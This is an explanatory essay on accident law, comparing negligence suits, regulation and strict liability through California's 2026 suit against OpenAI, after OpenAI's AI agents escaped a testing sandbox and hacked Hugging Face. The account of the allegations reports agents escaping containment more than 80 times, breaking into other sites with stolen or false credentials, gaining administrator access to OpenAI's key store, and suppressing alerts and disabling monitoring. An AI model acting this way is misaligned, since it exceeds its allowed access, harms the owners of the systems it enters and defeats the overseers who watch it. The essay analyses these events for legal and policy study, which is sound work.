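# Punishing one firm for a hazard the whole industry shares: liability, regulation and the cost of proving negligence

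## One firm in court, several firms with the same hazard

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state seemed to be singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued five AI developers together, including OpenAI.

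The dispute is a new case of an old problem in accident law. Several firms create the same hazard, an accident exposes one of them, and officials must decide whether to punish that firm, regulate the whole group, or change the rules on liability. Most of the relevant law is tort law, which provides remedies for harm that one party's wrongful or injurious act causes another. In the United States, judges made most of it, state by state. Its purposes include compensating the injured, deterring dangerous conduct and punishing wrongdoers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). A suit against a single firm can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, which is part of why people disagree about such suits.

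### Three meanings of "diffuse"

The word "diffuse", applied to a danger like this one, can describe three different situations, and a different legal tool fails in each.

Suppose five firms test similar agents in similar enclosures, and agents could escape from any of them. From here on, *diffuse risk* means only a hazard like this one, which many firms create by similar conduct. A suit against one firm leaves the hazard at the other four in place, and even that suit fails if nobody can trace the accident. If an escaped agent wrecks a hospital's network and erases the logs, and the five firms run equal numbers of such agents, each firm is 20% likely to be the source. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so the hospital loses against all five, although one of them certainly ran the agent.

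Some accidents can still be traced to one firm even when many firms pose the same hazard. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself announced in July that its agent had hacked Hugging Face. The company's complaint about being singled out is therefore relevant to whether the suit is fair and will do any good, but not to who caused the break-in.

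A single, obvious source can also do a little harm to each of many people. The essay *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* gives the example of a factory that pollutes a stream and costs each of 100 residents $10, for a total of $1,000. The factory ought to install a $750 filter, which would prevent all of the harm. But if only sixty residents can afford to sue, the factory expects to pay $600, which is cheaper than the filter. The filter becomes the cheaper choice only if more than 75 residents sue, and even sixty is a generous assumption, since few people go to court over $10. Individual suits for damages therefore fail to prevent the pollution. A class action, which joins many small claims in one case, can solve this problem, and so can an official who sues on everyone's behalf. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,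 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* similarly argues that people and organizations that rely on internet-connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

A risk may also not have hurt anyone yet. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the five developers from building or deploying new models. They cite cyberattacks that have already happened, but they also warn of a permanent loss of human control over the technology (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Nobody can collect damages for a catastrophe that has not occurred, and after a large enough one there might be nobody able to pay. The plaintiffs claim they have already been injured by having to divert resources from other planned work, but that loss is small compared with the one they fear. The usable tools against a risk that has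 not yet caused harm are a court order against the conduct or a rule that applies before any accident.

If many firms create a hazard, that is some reason to hesitate before suing only one. But if the harm is spread thinly over many victims, the state has a reason to sue, since most of the victims won't. Someone who says "the risk is diffuse, so leave it to regulators" may be relying on the number of firms involved or on the lack of any harm so far, and each argument needs a different reply.

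### What an accuser must prove

Negligence is the usual basis for making someone pay for an accident. It means failing to take the care a reasonable person or firm would have taken, and the plaintiff must normally prove four things.

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care. Motorists owe other road users reasonable care. Doctors owe their patients the care and prudence that prevail in the medical community, so for them the profession's own practice helps to set the standard.
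- Breach: the defendant fell short of that standard of care.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct enough for the law to count. Typically a defendant answers only for injuries that it could reasonably have anticipated.
- Harm: the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognizes. Courts are readier to hear claims for bodily injury and property damage than for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue.

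The hospital with the erased logs would have trouble proving causation, and anyone suing over the feared catastrophe would have trouble proving harm. The residents along the stream could prove all four elements, but the case might still not be worth bringing. When an accident is traceable and serious, as the Hugging Face break-in was, the two sides will probably argue mostly about breach, which depends on how much care was enough.

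The title of California's complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its statute on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The state has not sued for negligence, but its case still raises the question of care, because it alleges that OpenAI developed its models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. A judge can hardly assess that claim without some idea of which safeguards were worth having.

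### The Hand test

The best-known answer to how much care the law requires comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge. Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. According to his opinion, a tug's crew cast off a line between two tiers of barges on a January afternoon in 1944, and six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. The *Anna C* sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had left at five o'clock the previous afternoon, twenty-one hours before the barges broke loose.

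Hand reasoned that an owner's duty to guard against such accidents depends on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the injury if it does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Omitting the precautions is negligent when *B* is less than *P* times *L*. Hand did not assign figures to these quantities. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbor where barges were constantly being moved, and he left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

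Hand's review of earlier cases also bears on the defense that everyone does the same. In 1843 a judge held a schooner liable for breaking loose with nobody aboard, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbor. Yet Hand accepted that custom might settle whether a barge needs an attendant at night. So common practice is relevant to whether a firm took enough care, but following it does not automatically excuse the firm.

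Economists have since refined the test. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) lets *x* stand for spending on care, *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* for the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. At that point, one more dollar of care would prevent one dollar of expected harm. The test should therefore compare the cost of each *additional* precaution with the *reduction* in expected harm that it brings. The Harvard essay with the polluted stream illustrates this with fireproof paint. A first coat costs $30 and cuts the expected fire loss from $100 to $10. A second coat costs another $30 but removes only the last $10, so it isn't worth buying, even though the two coats together cost $60 and prevent $100 of expected loss.

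The same arithmetic works for an AI developer. In this invented example, which later sections reuse, a safeguard costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 4% to 1%.

| Per year | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $100 million |
| Chance of the accident | 4% | 1% |
| Expected harm | $200 million | $50 million |
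| Total cost to society | $200 million | $150 million |

The safeguard prevents $150 million of expected harm for $100 million, so omitting it is negligent. If it cost $180 million, omitting it would not be negligent, even though that is less than the total expected harm of $200 million. A firm that installs the safeguard and still has the accident, which happens in one year out of a hundred, has not been negligent and owes nothing.

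If courts apply this standard correctly and victims always sue, the firm will install the safeguard, because it costs $100 million and the expected damages without it are $200 million. Both conditions are hard to meet. A court has to know what the best level of care was, what care the firm took and how much harm followed. The verdict in the example also depends on the difference between two small probabilities that nobody can observe directly. If the safeguard lowered the risk only to 2.5%, it would prevent $75 million of expected harm for $100 million, and leaving it out would be reasonable. Honest experts could easily disagree by that much about a new technology.

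Scholars also dispute how well the formula describes what judges do. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test Hand used differs somewhat from the one modern theorists attribute to him. *The Domain of Torts*, a Columbia Law Review article, raises the more basic objection that courts do not weigh costs against benefits at all when the benefit is purely private. In such cases, it argues, someone who exposes others to a danger that they do not impose on her in return must pay for the harm, however much she gains. If that is right, much would depend on whether a court regards a new AI model as a public good or a source of private profit. The Hand test remains the clearest way to say what "enough care" means, and it is the test used here.

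### Rules, lawsuits and remedies

A government that wanted the $100 million safeguard in place could use a before-the-fact rule or after-the-fact liability. A before-the-fact rule applies whether or not harm has occurred. It might require a firm to install the safeguard, obtain a licence or pass an audit, and a firm breaks it on the first day it operates without the safeguard. After-the-fact liability is a payment or order that a court imposes because harm has occurred, and it leaves the firm to work out which precautions are worth buying.

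*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay in full for the harm (if not, it is "judgment-proof"), whether the firm might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that neither is sufficient alone, because regulators know too little about the risk to set the right rule, and firms that may escape suit or payment take too little care. Using both is generally better, so a person can favor new rules for every AI developer and still want California to win.

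A private plaintiff ordinarily sues over her own injury, while a public enforcer, such as a state attorney general, sues on the public's behalf and need not be a victim. The Florida Attorney General, who has also sued OpenAI, relies on authority to enforce the law "in the public interest". Public enforcers can also demand evidence before they sue. The California Attorney General served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September, and *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) states that the office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

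The remedies affect a firm's incentives differently. Damages compensate the victim and so rise with the harm, as the sums in the table require. Civil penalties go to the state, and a statute fixes their size. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), for instance, reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages, an injunction and the surrender of profits. At that rate, a firm that saves $100 million by leaving out a safeguard comes out ahead unless the court counts at least 10,000 violations. California's complaint lists civil penalties, abatement (an order to end the nuisance) and an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), but no damages. Such an injunction would arise from one past accident and then govern OpenAI's conduct whether or not another followed. In effect, it would be a before-the-fact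 rule that bound OpenAI but not its competitors.

### Four positions

Some would sue the firm that failed, arguing that the state should act where it can prove a violation and that competitors will heed the warning. Others prefer common rules, arguing that when the whole industry creates a hazard, every firm should have to take precautions before an accident happens. A third group favors strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so courts don't have to decide how much care was enough. A fourth group would hold the industry collectively responsible, with several developers sharing the cost of a harm even when nobody can show which of them caused it.

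## The case for suing the firm that failed

The case for suing OpenAI alone starts with the break-in, which OpenAI has acknowledged its own agents carried out. If OpenAI took less care than it should have, a suit makes it pay for that without charging competitors that tested their agents more carefully. A rule for the whole industry is worse at separating careful developers from careless ones, because a developer that already contained its agents securely would still have to pay for audits and wait for approvals. California also doesn't have to wait for new legislation, because it is relying on general statutes that it passed long before chatbots existed. A lawsuit also gives the state's lawyers a way to obtain records that OpenAI has not published.

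This argument works only if OpenAI was at fault. An accident does not prove carelessness, because in the running example even a developer that buys the $100 million safeguard has an accident one year in a hundred. The argument therefore depends a good deal on which failings California alleges and how many it can prove.

### What California alleges

Nobody disputes the core event. OpenAI said in its July 21 announcement, as Boone reports, that the agent had first escaped from an isolated testing environment, or sandbox. Much of the rest comes from the complaint, in which the state pleads its facts "on information and belief", meaning that its lawyers believe them but have not yet proved them.

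According to the California Attorney General, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and carry out attacks on their own, and that they sometimes take destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. OpenAI builds protections into the models it releases, but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. Keeping these models off the internet therefore depended more on the sandbox, which the state alleges was flawed. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already got out and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

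Taken alone, removing the protections is weak evidence of carelessness, because a developer has to see what a model does without them to know how dangerous it is. But a model without protections is more dangerous and needs a stronger sandbox, and OpenAI's failure to act on the warning signs is harder to excuse. Under the Hand test, each sign raised the probability of harm that OpenAI should have assumed, and investigating agents that had already escaped would presumably have cost far less than rebuilding the sandbox. The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two failings: knowing about the danger and not acting, or monitoring too poorly to notice it. California will probably need to show which happened.

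The state also accuses OpenAI of deception. OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to hold them. The state alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta's weekly newsletter: "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety."

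Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's later disclosures. Bonta cites a report in which the company revealed that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and another which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both date from the autumn, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in July. They are better evidence that the danger continues, which a judge will want to know before ordering a company to change how it works.

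According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several of the incidents that the state describes. Agents got into RubyGems, a repository of shared code, and there were also incidents at the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents took data from Australian government websites. In one case they gained administrator access to key OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says that some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

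The figure of eighty escapes is hard to interpret without discovery dates and a comparison with other companies. The complaint describes similar attacks that OpenAI and others identified only after July. If an agent escaped in May and nobody noticed until August, the escape shows that OpenAI was not watching closely, but not that it knew its sandbox leaked. The figure also doesn't establish whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors, because a company that runs more tests, or counts its failures more honestly, will report more of them.

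Finally, California alleges that OpenAI obstructed its inquiry. The state announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It served the subpoena a month later. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the office.

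Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can publish long reports on some incidents while withholding the list of the others. Supporters can fairly reply that this is why they want a lawsuit. Once it begins, the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalize a party that refuses. The public might still learn little if the judge seals the evidence or the parties settle early.

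### How the state avoids a negligence case

California relies on two bodies of law. Under the first, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state needs to prove only that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, not all three. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, explains how the complaint uses each.

- **Unlawful** practices are those that break some other law. The UCL borrows the violation and adds its own remedies. Here the state borrows the law of public nuisance.
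- **Fraudulent** practices are those likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the deception and lost money. California points to OpenAI's statements about safety. It also points to the agents' own conduct, since they entered other systems by impersonation and with stolen or false credentials, and it treats that as deception by OpenAI.
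- **Unfair** practices are harder to define, and California's courts have used several tests. One weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Another asks whether the practice offends a policy that the legislature has already adopted. The state's complaint about missing safeguards belongs here.

The elements of public nuisance come mostly from California's Civil Code. A nuisance is something that is harmful to health or obstructs the free use of property, and so interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. To be public, it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, though not necessarily to the same degree. Courts also require that the interference be substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant created it or helped to. California argues that the break-ins obstructed the free use of property and that OpenAI's unsafe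 practices endanger people and businesses with internet-connected devices.

The state has less to prove than a plaintiff who must establish the four elements of negligence. It does not have to show that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care, or put a figure on anyone's losses. For the deception claim, it does not have to show that the misleading statements led to the break-in. Most usefully, it does not have to prove how much care was enough, or that a better sandbox was worth the money. OpenAI's own assurances set the standard, so the state has to compare what the company said with what it did.

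But if a court found only deception, it could order OpenAI to stop making the claims, and OpenAI could comply without changing its tests. To get a court to order changes to the tests, California would probably have to win on unfairness or nuisance. Those claims bring back the weighing of costs and benefits, because asking whether a practice does more harm than good, or whether an interference was "unreasonable", is close to asking Hand's question.

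Nuisance may even be harder to prove than negligence in one respect. A firm can be negligent about a danger it didn't know about but should have. When a group of California cities and counties sued former makers of lead paint for nuisance, an appeals court held in 2017 that they had to prove the companies actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes. The governments proved it. If a court required the same proof from California now, evidence that OpenAI noticed warning signs and ignored them would help the state much more than evidence that it missed them.

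Applying an old law to a new danger is also risky. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that the trial court had extended nuisance law too far. California has its own nuisance law, and the lead-paint case suggests that its courts are more receptive. Still, suing "needs no new law" only in the sense that it needs no new statute. A victory would require judges to decide that a sandbox with security holes can be a public nuisance, which is a legal question that evidence about OpenAI can't settle.

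### What the state wants

Vinyas lists six things that California asks the court for:

- an injunction against the practices that the state considers unfair competition
- an order to abate the nuisance
- restitution, or the return of money and property gained through unfair competition
- disgorgement, or the surrender of profits from it
- a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, from each OpenAI entity
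- legal fees

The penalty could be trivial or enormous, depending on what counts as a violation. The complaint names two entities, the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit arm, OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation per entity, the total would be $400,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted every misleading message to the public, the total could be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. Here too the deception claim is probably the state's most valuable one, because a company makes far more statements than it has accidents.

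Money aside, the injunction and the abatement order might change how OpenAI tests its models. Vinyas calls these requests "somewhat underspecified". Garrett Baker, replying to the post, doubts that the case can move fast enough to have any effect unless California seeks a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before trial. The objection is serious because lawsuits against large companies often take years, and by the time of a verdict OpenAI may have replaced the models and the sandbox that the case is about.

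### Florida, eight other states and the FTC

Florida has already tried the faster route, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, seven weeks before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mostly concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users. It alleges that the chatbot has aided mass shooters, encouraged suicide and addicted children, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. Its ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for a defective product, deceptive practices and public nuisance, and it seeks damages, including punitive damages. According to the Florida Attorney General, state prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation before the lawsuit, after reviewing ChatGPT's conversations with the man who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

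A negligence claim of this kind gives a defendant more to contest. In a private suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These arguments about foreseeability and duty would be much weaker in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's agents carried out that attack during OpenAI's own tests, and no outsider chose to commit it.

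In September a federal judge returned Florida's suit to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On September 28 the state asked that court for a temporary injunction. According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), it wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The motion brings the agents into the case by citing the Hugging Face and RubyGems attacks, among others. In it, the state also claims that OpenAI and Altman have in effect endorsed the request: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. But a developer can want a slowdown for everyone and still object to one that binds only itself while its competitors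 continue.

Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that these states coordinated their complaints, used the same outside lawyers and shared long identical passages, though each sued separately in its own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. The suits also mention the agents, and Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests them.

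| | Florida | Eight states | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sued on | June 1 | October 14 | November 16 |
| Main subject | Harm to ChatGPT's users and the public, especially children | False assurances that ChatGPT is safe | Agents that escape during testing |
| Role of the agents | Added by the September motion | One concern among several; a separate count in Iowa | The core of the case |

The states differ most in whom they consider the agents' victims. California treats the owners of the attacked computers and the public at large as victims, while most of the other states, Vinyas notes, treat the incidents mainly as something OpenAI concealed from ChatGPT's customers. California's view seems closer to what went wrong, since Hugging Face was harmed as a target and would have been no safer had ChatGPT's users known the truth. The other states are more precise about what they want done,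 with requests ranging from the disclosure of incidents to a halt on new models until outsiders have verified the guardrails.

At least eleven states have now sued OpenAI, counting California and Texas, whose suit Vinyas also lists. The company could lose in one court and win in another on much the same facts, and it might face several different orders about how to test a model. Anyone who favors suing the firm that failed has to accept some of this inconsistency, because each state enforces its own law.

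The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is conducting a wider inquiry that covers Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as well as OpenAI. Investigating both developers is compatible with punishing only one. Officials who can see how both companies contain and monitor their agents are better placed to judge whether a developer was careless or unlucky, and they might learn whether 80 losses of control is a high number.

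### When carelessness stops paying

The running example shows how strong the threat of a suit must be before a developer takes care. Without the $100 million safeguard, the developer has a 4% chance each year of causing a $5 billion accident. It won't expect to pay for all of that harm, since the victims may never identify the culprit or may fail to prove that it was careless. Let *q* be the chance that, after an accident, they prove fault and collect in full. The careless developer then expects to pay, each year,

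*q* × 4% × $5 billion = *q* × $200 million.

The careful developer spends $100 million on the safeguard and owes nothing. A developer that cares only about money therefore buys the safeguard if *q* is at least one half. Carelessness costs an expected $60 million a year if *q* is 30%, which is less than the safeguard, and $120 million if *q* is 60%, which is more.

The threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the expected harm without it, so it falls as the precaution gets cheaper. If an equally effective precaution cost $20 million, the developer would buy it even if victims could prove fault only one time in ten. Negligence suits are therefore best at enforcing cheap and obvious precautions. Following up reports of escaped agents looks like one, if California is right about the signs OpenAI overlooked.

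Sparing careful firms also strengthens the threat of liability, because a firm gains less from being careful the more often courts punish it for bad luck. Suppose a careful developer's expected harm is $50 million a year, and courts wrongly blame it for one in five of its accidents. It then expects to pay $10 million in damages on top of the $100 million for the safeguard. The safeguard is worth buying only if carelessness would cost the firm at least $110 million, which requires *q* to be at least 55%.

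In theory, a single suit can change the behavior of firms that nobody has sued. A competitor might have left out the safeguard because it estimated *q* at 30%. If California's victory persuaded it that the true figure was 60%, it would buy the safeguard without the state having to file another case. Whether real developers respond this way is an empirical question, and they might learn other lessons, such as how to keep incidents quiet.

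The July accident suggests that *q* is high for accidents of its kind, because Hugging Face noticed the attack, OpenAI admitted its part, and a state with many lawyers took an interest. But OpenAI did not notice the attack until Hugging Face did. Less vigilant victims may never find out that an agent has been in their systems, and their losses lower *q*.

The formula also assumes that the careless firm pays for the whole harm, and California is not asking for damages. The careless developer saves $100 million every year but has an accident only about once in 25 years, so the penalty for an accident must reach $2.5 billion to deter it, even if the state is certain to win. At $2,500 per violation, that would take a million violations. Disgorgement would not be enough either, because a firm that gives up only what it gained is no worse off than if it had been careful, and it keeps the gain whenever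 it escapes. Victims can still bring their own claims for damages, and an injunction can require the safeguard, but without either of these, carelessness could remain profitable even if California wins.

### OpenAI's reply

In its public response, OpenAI does not deny the attack. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" since the incident, meaning cases in which agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying such cases. His main objection is still that the state has singled out OpenAI.

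If careful developers also lose control of their agents, an escape is weak evidence that OpenAI was careless. Florida's own motion lends this argument some support by citing an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic.

But as a defense to the charge of carelessness, the objection could also help California's case. Hand held that common practice does not by itself excuse a firm. And if every major lab has identified the danger, as Pusateri says, then it is almost by definition foreseeable, which is what California is trying to prove. The repairs since July are relevant to whether a court order against OpenAI is still needed, but they do not show that the company took enough care beforehand. California's rules of evidence also prevent the state from using the repairs to prove that the company was careless.

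The objection is weakest against the allegations specific to OpenAI, that it misrepresented its sandboxes and overlooked signs that its agents had already escaped. Whether other labs' sandboxes also leak has no bearing on either allegation. If California can prove both, it has a good reason to sue OpenAI in particular, regardless of the law on selective enforcement. The case for suing OpenAI alone is much weaker if the state can prove only that the agents escaped.

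Pusateri also said that OpenAI would keep working with the Attorney General on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". The company has a commercial reason to prefer such standards to an injunction, since its competitors would also have to pay to meet them.

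## The case for rules that bind every firm

The case for common standards can be sound even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in them. A common rule would cover the developers that California has not sued, and it would apply before another accident happens. But officials would have to decide how much care to require of companies they don't fully understand.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell treats the choice as a practical one that depends on four facts about the activity.

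The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Under liability the firm chooses its own precautions, while under regulation an authority chooses them. Shavell's companion article gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard. No authority could know how likely that tree is to hit the neighbor's garage, so it makes sense to let the man decide and to make him pay if he gets it wrong. But everyone knows that speeding through a school zone is too dangerous, and officials can easily find out how to pasteurize milk, so regulation makes sense in those cases.

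Two more tests concern whether a firm will have to pay for the harm it causes. A firm with $10 million in assets has no financial reason to care whether its accident costs $10 million or $10 billion. A firm may also never be sued, because its victims cannot trace the harm, the harm appears only after many years, or each victim loses too little to bother. These problems weaken liability but not regulation, since a firm has to meet a safety standard before it may operate.

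The last test is what each system costs to run. Courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas inspectors have to check every firm, including those that would never have had an accident. If precautions prevented all harm, liability would cost nothing to administer because nobody would have a reason to sue, but the state would still have to pay its inspectors.

Shavell thinks the law already roughly follows this pattern. It leaves most everyday accidents to the courts and regulates serious hazards to health and the environment much more closely. He is cautious about this claim because interest groups also influence what governments regulate.

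### Why Shavell would use both

In Shavell's companion model, each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for every firm, and its best choice is the level of care that would suit the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

Liability lets each firm adjust its care to its own risk, but the threat is too weak. A firm with assets *y* that faces suit with probability *q* does not minimize the full social cost, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, but only

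*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*).

The firm behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is. Dangerous firms still take more care than safe ones, up to the limit of their assets, but all of them take too little.

Regulation and liability can partly correct each other when used together. The regulator sets a minimum, and liability pushes the more dangerous firms above it. In Shavell's numerical example, firms could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the ideal spending on care is about $69 for the least dangerous firm and $92 for the most dangerous. Without liability, a regulator should require $86.12. With liability, the best minimum depends on how strong the threat of paying damages is.

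| Each firm's assets | Chance of suit after an accident | Best minimum spending on care | Firms that the minimum affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

When suits are likely, the regulator can set a low minimum, because lowering it changes the behavior of only the safest firms. Fear of liability keeps the others above it. When suits are unlikely and firms have few assets, as in the bottom row, no firm does more than the minimum and liability adds nothing. The model leaves out the cost of running either system, so it may overstate the advantage of combining regulation with liability.

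Regulators have a further role in an extension of the model. Sometimes an authority knows about a danger that firms underestimate, but can't easily explain it to them. Liability then works badly even if every victim sues, because a firm can't respond to a danger it doesn't perceive.

### Applying the tests to frontier AI

Developers know more about their models than any official does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, gives this as a reason the law lets companies design their own risk management. This knowledge favors liability over regulation, but perhaps only modestly. OpenAI designed and ran the July test, and it still learned of the attack from the victim. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer would also know things that no single developer does, such as which kinds of sandbox fail most often.

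Ability to pay favors rules where the worst accidents are concerned, since no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

Liability also deters firms less when they might escape suit, and victims can't sue over break-ins they don't know about. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and others may have had none, may not have noticed them, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

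Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, as Shavell (2012) argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. The advantage is probably smaller in this industry, because inspecting a handful of frontier developers takes much less work than inspecting every restaurant in California, and a trial over whether a sandbox was adequate would be expensive.

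The four tests therefore give different results, partly because AI accidents differ. Liability suits an accident like the one in July, which investigators traced to a solvent company within days. It works badly for a break-in that nobody detects, or for a disaster that causes more damage than the company can pay for. Since a state can't choose which kind of accident it will get, Shavell's combination of a modest minimum standard for every firm, with liability on top, seems about right.

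### A safeguard that only one developer has to buy

Shavell's model treats each firm separately, so it leaves out competition. Suppose a court orders OpenAI to buy the $100 million safeguard from the running example. Its four competitors can skip the safeguard and spend the money on computing power. If customers can't tell which developer is safer, they won't pay OpenAI extra for its care, and it will fall behind. Every developer can foresee this, so none wants to be the first to adopt the safeguard voluntarily. A rule that makes all five buy it removes the competitive disadvantage. The largest disadvantage may be delay, since a developer that stops testing for two months to repair its sandbox may release its next model after everyone else.

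The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED. The finding is some evidence of competitive pressure, which would explain why all four retreated from similar promises, but it isn't proof.

OpenAI's own behavior also fits. In August it asked California to strengthen the state's AI safety law, which the company had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). But a company under investigation has good reason to look cooperative, so the request is only weak evidence about its motives.

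The competitive argument fails if the other developers already have the safeguard. An order against OpenAI would then only end an unfair advantage, because OpenAI would have been saving $100 million a year at the public's expense. Outsiders mostly don't know whether the other developers have it. The same $100 million cost would also weigh more heavily on smaller developers. It would take 0.5% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million.

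### Should compliance protect a developer from lawsuits?

Rules might also help developers by making liability more predictable. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) models safe firms, for which an extra precaution would waste money, and unsafe firms, which ought to take it. After an accident, a court can tell whether a firm took the precaution, but it sometimes mistakes a safe firm for an unsafe one and orders it to pay. A safe firm that expects such mistakes may decide not to operate.

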